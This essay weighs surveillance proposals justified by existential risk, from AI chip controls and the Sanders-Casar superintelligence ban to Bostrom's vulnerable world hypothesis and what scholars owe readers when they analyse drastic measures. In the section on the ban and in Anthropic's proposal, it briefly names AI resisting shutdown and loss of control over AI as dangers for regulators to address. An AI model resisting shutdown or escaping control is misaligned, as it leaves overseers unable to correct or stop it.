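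The American government adopted today's chip controls mainly out of concern about a rival state rather than existential risk. When it restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it said that China was using them to modernise its armed forces and commit human rights abuses. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location verification on exported chips so that officials could detect smuggling. Nvidia objected to building remote controls into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe also favour location checks, because a treaty limiting AI would need a way to find the chips.

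### A halt backed by force

In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs for the sake of human survival, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down large clusters of chips, track every such chip sold, and lower the limit on computing power as methods improved. They could use air strikes against data centres that broke these rules. He later stressed that he meant governments enforcing a treaty, and that he opposed violence by individuals.

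Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, developed the proposal in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In November 2025, researchers at their institute published a draft agreement with a similar limit, equivalent to 16 H100 chips, that would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform that many operations, so the chip limit leaves a wide margin for more efficient training methods.

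Very few households own eight chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so even this strict rule would not affect most people. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to make it illegal to publish research into more powerful and efficient AI methods, which is closer to what critics fear. Such research may need only a few people and a modest computer, so to stop it reliably, an agency would have to know what researchers were writing and telling one another.

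American law provides a precedent by treating information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. The United States enforced that rule without monitoring the whole population. But weapons designers mostly worked in a few government laboratories, while AI researchers work in companies and universities all over the world.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

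Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown.

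Extinction is an explicit reason for the bill. Sanders called AI "an existential threat to humanity" when he introduced it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill because he thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The sponsors also have other reasons. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) reports that the announcement followed a string of cyberattacks that used AI, and that Sanders and Casar have both warned of mass job losses.

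Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the libertarian case against the bill, objecting that the bill seems to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Many accepted laws do the same, including those against making explosives without a licence. Such laws punish a specific act, unlike preventive detention.

Reason has a stronger objection to the bill's wording. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "precursor" trait, defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. One listed trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own description the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The criminal penalties cover reckless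 violations as well as deliberate ones.

The ban on possession brings the bill closest to monitoring ordinary people. An AI model is a file that people can copy, so if someone had already released a banned model for download, the police might have to search private computers or watch internet traffic to find the copies. Monitoring a system in use could also reveal what its users say to it. Sanders and Casar do not explain in their summary how the agency would protect those conversations.

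The sponsors made their case before Reason's article appeared. Casar complained that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defend the maximum sentence of 20 years by comparing it with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison answers the complaint that the punishment is extreme, at least for anyone who agrees that the danger is comparable, but it doesn't address the complaint about vagueness, because people developing a nuclear weapon have little doubt about what they are building.

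Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI, which might be easier to define. The AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Republican-controlled Congress.

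### Amodei's plan to slow AI down

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wants the government to control AI development without a general halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law requiring developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. The law would also limit how quickly AI could improve itself. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases.

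The plan is narrower than Bostrom's surveillance system partly because Amodei sees the danger differently. He thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Regulators would have to watch everyone if nuclear weapons were easy to make, as in Bostrom's thought experiment, but if Amodei is right about AI, they need to watch only the developers.

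In June 2026, Anthropic proposed giving the government power to block dangerous models. According to Quartz (2026), the proposal covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The dangers it listed were biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up its own development. Some of these could lead to extinction, but a voter who cared only about the next ten years would also have reason to fear them.

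David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The June thresholds would address much of this objection, because start-ups below them would be exempt. But they would also exempt smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, which VandeHei and Allen point out have long worried safety advocates. Covering those models too would strengthen Sacks's objection and require the government to check many more people.

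Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related worry about Amodei's first essay in September. He asked whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Amodei now says that only a law can ensure that every company complies. This reasonably addresses enforcement, but his company still has an interest in what the law requires.

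Anthropic has also accepted some delays of its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve future ones. This wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

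### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that can block a training run for safety reasons could misuse that power against a company it dislikes. Anthropic is already in court over a different power, which it believes lets the Pentagon punish companies that refuse its demands.

The dispute began with two limits in Anthropic's contracts, which prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events as the court described them. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and gave him three days to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's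 products removed within 180 days.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk to national security. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with one by a federal court in northern California on a parallel designation. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in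 three major cases since 2018. The panel's decision stands unless the full court reverses it.

Amodei writes that he helped found Anthropic to reduce the risks of AI, and the company lost government business rather than drop its limits, including one on surveillance. This is evidence against the idea that people who fear an AI catastrophe will naturally support state surveillance. But ordinary concern for civil liberties would also explain the refusal, and the limit on surveillance protects only Americans.

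The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses of Claude, and its demand does not prove that it planned to use Claude for mass surveillance. But a secret court had approved the NSA's telephone programme, so a promise to obey the law is weaker protection than a contract that rules out mass surveillance.

### The reasons governments give

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It requires federal officials to assess threats such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and new technologies, and to plan how to protect civilians, but it gives them no new power to monitor anyone. Boris Johnson referred to Toby Ord in a 2021 speech to the United Nations about climate change, and that reference did not concern surveillance either.

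The vulnerable world hypothesis could have had influence even though there is no public case of it. Intelligence agencies keep many of their reasons secret, and an official can absorb an idea without knowing where it came from. But governments have built extensive surveillance systems without needing the hypothesis, and some of these systems are older than Bostrom's paper. Chinese police were using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang by 2018, as part of what the government called a campaign against terrorism and extremism.

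The other five systems that Sania and colleagues compare also have familiar purposes. American police use Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras to find stolen cars and suspects. British police use facial recognition vans to look for wanted people, and Moscow's authorities use a system called Sfera for the same purpose. Amsterdam developed SlimmeCheck to detect errors and fraud in welfare applications, and the Israeli army used Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza.

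One of the broadest recent surveillance proposals in a democracy was aimed at child abuse. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to scan private messages for abuse images and attempts to groom children. The scanning could have covered millions of people not suspected of any crime.

Flock's cameras are an example of the drift towards wider monitoring that Bostrom described. Many American towns installed them to fight local crime. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had also been searching the camera network to help federal immigration officers.

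## What do scholars owe their readers when they analyse drastic measures?

Scholars are free to analyse drastic measures, but they should make their argument hard to mistake for a recommendation and examine the harms as carefully as the benefits. No official is publicly known to have used Bostrom's argument to defend surveillance, but scholars have to decide how to write before they know who will use their work.

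### The dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum

When Cremer announced *Democratising Risk* on the EA Forum in December 2021, some commenters discussed how to read Bostrom. One, whose name no longer appears on the site, called the paper's treatment of Bostrom "very uncharitable". The commenter wrote that Bostrom had put forward the vulnerable world as a hypothesis and was not proposing extreme policing for the world as it is. The commenter also quoted Bostrom's passage on the dangers of surveillance and global governance, and said that he discussed them "at length".

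Cremer replied that the important thing was who read Bostrom and how they understood him, and that it "doesn't matter" whether he was speculating or wanted worldwide surveillance. He had published the idea in a policy journal, with a box listing policy implications, and presented it in Aeon, at TED and on Sam Harris's podcast. It had also come out as a book in German.

Another commenter thought the movement was too quick to excuse troubling claims as hypothetical. On this view, an argument about ubiquitous surveillance is not harmless if it is likely to make some readers even slightly more open to such surveillance in practice. The commenter held that a text can be speculative philosophy, which may be bold, or policy guidance, which calls for extreme caution, but it "can't be both at once".

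The first commenter was right that Cremer and Kemp had misdescribed Bostrom. Whether Bostrom argued that the world needs extreme surveillance depends on what he wrote, not on how people react to it. But the commenter's defence was too generous, because Bostrom's reason for surveillance applies even while the hypothesis is uncertain, and only three of the six sentences in the passage on dangers are specifically about surveillance.

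Cremer's principle also conflicts with the defence of her own paper, which appealed to what she and Kemp meant. In the post, they asked readers to respond to their arguments and not to the paper's "perceived tone", and said that anyone who took it as an attack had misunderstood. It would be more consistent to judge what any author argued by the text, and to judge how careful the author should have been by the likely effects on readers.

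A text can be both philosophy and policy guidance if readers can easily tell which is which. Climate scientists calculate what would follow from emissions that may never happen, and governments use the results. Bostrom's paper contains both an imaginary history of the atomic bomb and practical advice about companies that make DNA.

### Responsibility for being misread

An author is not to blame when someone deliberately cuts the word "not" out of a sentence. But an author can often predict what honest readers in a hurry will miss, and shares the blame when they are misled that way. Similarly, a pharmacist who prints the dose in large type and the warning on the back has told customers everything, but still shares the blame if some of them take the medicine when they shouldn't.

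Bostrom had evidence that people were misreading him. In 2019, months before the journal published his paper, Cherwell reported that he had argued for mass surveillance. The text may have been final by then, but he had two more years to clarify his position before the Aeon article, which dropped the word "general" from the closing advice. In another discussion on the EA Forum, a critic admitted being "a little sloppy" about what Bostrom recommended. A commenter who found that critic unfair still thought Bostrom "could and should have been clearer", because so many people had got the same impression.

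How likely and how harmful misuse has to be depends on what the author would have to do to prevent it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence in a case about a barge that broke loose from a pier. A person is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of taking a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the harm. For a piece of writing, *P* should count only misuse that would not have happened anyway, since governments have built plenty of surveillance without any help from philosophers.

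Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a government uses a paper to pass a law it could not otherwise have passed, and that the law imprisons 50,000 innocent people. The expected harm is five wrongful imprisonments, which is ample reason to spend an afternoon rewriting the summary but a much weaker reason to withhold the paper. If the analysis also has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an attack that would kill 100 million people, withholding it means a hundred more deaths in expectation.

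This test is unreliable when the possible harm is enormous. If *L* is a permanent world tyranny, almost any *P* seems to justify silence, just as a tiny chance of preventing extinction seems to justify surveillance. Critics who reject this reasoning as a case for surveillance should not use it to justify censorship. But the test does show that authors should take easy precautions even against unlikely misuse.

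### Herman Kahn and the unthinkable

Herman Kahn faced similar accusations after he published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force. In the book, he estimated how many Americans would die in nuclear wars of different sizes and how long the economy would take to recover. One table ranges from two million dead and a recovery of one year to 160 million dead and a recovery of 100 years. Kahn thought nuclear war was possible whatever anyone felt about it, and that leaders should care about the difference between 20 million deaths and 100 million.

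In *Scientific American*, the mathematician James Newman called Kahn's book "a moral tract on mass murder". Kahn offered the magazine an article in reply, but the editor turned it down, saying he saw little point in thinking about the unthinkable. Kahn used the phrase as the title of his next book.

Newman's outrage did not show that Kahn was wrong. A more serious criticism was that leaders who expected their country to survive a nuclear war might be more willing to risk one. If shelters and other preparations cut the deaths in a war from 100 million to 40 million, they would still increase the expected number of deaths if they made war more than two and a half times as likely. Nobody could measure how preparations affected the likelihood of war, but an author who wanted leaders to prepare for nuclear war still had to address the question.

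Kahn also learned how easily an author can lose control of how a vivid example is used. He described a Doomsday Machine, a computer-controlled device that would destroy all human life if the Soviet Union took some prohibited action. He used it to show that the most frightening deterrent is not the best one, and he considered the machine unacceptable because nobody could control it. Stanley Kubrick then put one in his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), and many viewers thought the title character was partly based on Kahn. Similarly, Bostrom gave his freedom tag an Orwellian name as a warning, but journalists reported the tag as his proposal.

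Kahn made firm recommendations that his opponents could attack directly, including a large programme of fallout shelters. Bostrom gave a reason for surveillance without concluding whether it was justified, which makes him harder to accuse fairly and harder to argue with.

### The ticking bomb

In a familiar thought experiment, the police have caught a terrorist who planted a bomb in a city and will not say where it is. Many people think the police should use torture if it would get the answer in time. The philosopher Fritz Allhoff argues that a moral theory is implausible if it cannot accommodate this intuition.

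In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, Luban (2007) objects that the ticking-bomb example unfairly assumes that the bomb exists and that officials know they have the right man. In a real case from 1995, police in the Philippines tortured a suspect for weeks and learned of an al-Qaeda plot to blow up eleven American airliners. They presumably knew nothing of the plot when they started, so they would also have tortured a man who knew nothing.

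The example also describes a single desperate decision, but governments adopt torture as a practice, which requires them to train torturers, write guidelines and find doctors to keep the victims alive. According to Luban, Israeli interrogators were allowed to use milder forms of torture in emergencies, and were torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives before the Supreme Court backtracked in 1999.

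Shue (2006) argues in *Torture in Dreamland* that the ticking-bomb example adds convenient features, such as a captive who quickly tells the truth, and leaves out the institution that any real torturer would need. In 1978 he had granted that torture might be permissible in a case exactly like the example, but warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics".

Granting the exception also changes the subject of the debate. *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”* (2010) points out that people who grant it then have to discuss how serious the consequences must be to justify torture, and that the consequences of a terrorist attack can be enormous.

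The Prindle Institute reports that Boris Johnson, Theresa May and other British politicians used the ticking bomb example before a parliamentary committee to defend the possibility of authorising torture. Similar examples appear in debates about surveillance. Gelman (2006), in a post also titled *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, recalls that officials who wanted access to encryption keys kept asking what would happen if they could not save a kidnapped girl.

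### Are easy nukes a ticking bomb?

Bostrom's story of easy nukes, like the ticking bomb story, assumes too much certainty. Its readers know from the start that anyone can destroy a city with glass, metal and a battery, but real governments would not know whether such an invention was coming. Luban also fears that officials will treat al-Qaeda itself as the ticking bomb, so that any useful intelligence would justify torture. Bostrom similarly moves from one imagined weapon to protection against every weapon that someone might invent.

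Luban asks whether a one in a hundred chance that a captive knows something should be enough to torture him. Bostrom uses a similar number in his example of what frightened governments might do, where they lock people up for a chance just above one in a hundred.

But Luban's point about practices has less force against Bostrom, who described surveillance as a permanent institution, with monitoring stations, officers and inspectors. The easy nukes scenario also doesn't force most readers to give up an absolute rule, because although many people think torture is always wrong, few think the same of a wiretap that a judge has approved. Bostrom adds a reason for surveillance that gets stronger as the probability of a black ball rises, which leaves people arguing over a probability that nobody can estimate.

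A reader can accept harsh measures in an imaginary world and still reject them in this one. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* treats these as separate questions. It first rejects the kind of mass surveillance Bostrom explored, arguing that the main existential risks come from armed forces and large companies, so watching individuals would bring little benefit. It then considers a world in which anyone with a microwave could have a nuclear weapon, which it calls a "contrived hypothetical".

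Thought experiments are useful for testing principles. The "easy nukes" thought experiment, which imagines a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make, gives good reason to doubt that ubiquitous surveillance would be wrong in every possible world, but very little reason to think a government should build it now.

### Why publish at all?

The economist Milton Friedman wrote that what people do in a crisis will "depend on the ideas that are lying around". The Patriot Act is a good example, since American officials had wanted many of its powers for years before the attacks of 2001. This seems to count against publishing a detailed plan for surveillance, because the plan might be available when people panic.

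Police forces and companies that sell cameras will draw up plans for surveillance whatever philosophers do. If independent scholars avoid the subject, the only detailed proposals may come from people who would gain power or money from them. Open analysis gives other people time to find faults and suggest something better. Bostrom's paper prompted Ćirković to suggest work on deradicalisation, and Hobson and Corry to warn about appeals to security.

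In the comments on Cremer and Kemp's post, one person argued that funders have a responsibility to reduce the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm if people believed them. Others replied that people should argue against bad ideas rather than suppress them. Someone then asked whether that included instructions for making untraceable poisons, or ideas about which biological weapons could kill everyone. Exceptions for such information are reasonable, but they do not cover an argument for surveillance. One person can follow a recipe for poison in secret, whereas a government that wants to put cameras on everyone needs the help of many people, who can hear the objections first.

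Critics need the same freedom. Cremer and Kemp wrote 28 versions of their paper and sent it to more than 20 reviewers, and they say some people tried to stop its publication, largely because those people feared offending funders. Several funders replied in the comments that they would not hold such criticism against anyone. That helped, but researchers who depend on a few donors may still be cautious.

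### Standards for conditional analysis

The dispute suggests five standards, though some of them need changes before they are workable. Bostrom's 2019 paper meets none of them completely.

Readers of a policy journal may reasonably expect advice they can use. The commenter who wanted a clear line between philosophy and policy suggested that Bostrom should have chosen a philosophy journal instead of *Global Policy*. That might have reduced the risk of misuse, but security scholars would have been more likely to miss the paper, and Hobson and Corry answered him in the same journal. *Global Policy* was a reasonable choice for a paper with practical advice on biotechnology. TED was a worse venue for the argument, because the audience heard about the necklace but not about its dangers.

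**Scholars owe readers summaries that keep the conditions**, because an official may read only the first page. Bostrom accurately wrote in his policy box that a "general capacity" to handle certain inventions would need worldwide surveillance, but he stated only in the main text that he would not judge the policy. He could have added one sentence to the box: "This paper does not assess whether such a system would do more good than harm." By Hand's test, this omission is the clearest failure, because fixing it would have taken almost no effort.

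An author should investigate the costs of a drastic measure as carefully as its benefits, though not necessarily at equal length, since one good page can be worth more than ten bad ones. Bostrom worked through his imaginary Szilard's problem step by step and estimated what it would cost to monitor each person. He did not work through what would happen if a surveillance system passed from a careful government to a vindictive one. He had some excuse, since he had already co-edited the book that contains Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism. But someone who reads only the 2019 paper will learn much more about how technology could destroy civilisation than about how surveillance could go wrong.

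Bostrom's six sentences on the dangers all describe what "could" or "might" happen, and none gives a real case, though there are many. In 1963 the American attorney general, Robert Kennedy, approved wiretaps on Martin Luther King because of suspected communists among his advisers. The FBI then bugged King's hotel rooms, and in 1964 it anonymously sent him a recording and a letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. Such a case shows readers that officials in a democracy have used a security power against a peaceful opponent, which a list of possibilities does not.

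Cremer and Kemp want the field to make its policy recommendations more democratic. They call for surveys and public deliberation, and say that experts who dismiss the public's moral intuitions need strong arguments. A commenter objected that majorities have often been badly wrong, for instance about slavery and women's rights. That is a good reason not to let public opinion decide what scholars may conclude, but a much weaker reason to leave the public out of a decision about whether everyone must wear a camera.

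Cremer answered that the paper never proposed replacing experts with citizens. Britain's climate assembly, for example, combined the two by having randomly chosen citizens hear from experts and then recommend policies. An author could also ask civil liberties lawyers, historians of policing and people from groups the police have mistreated to comment on a draft, without giving them a veto. Bostrom suggested that 100 random citizens could review suspicious footage, but a similar group could also consider whether to have the cameras at all.
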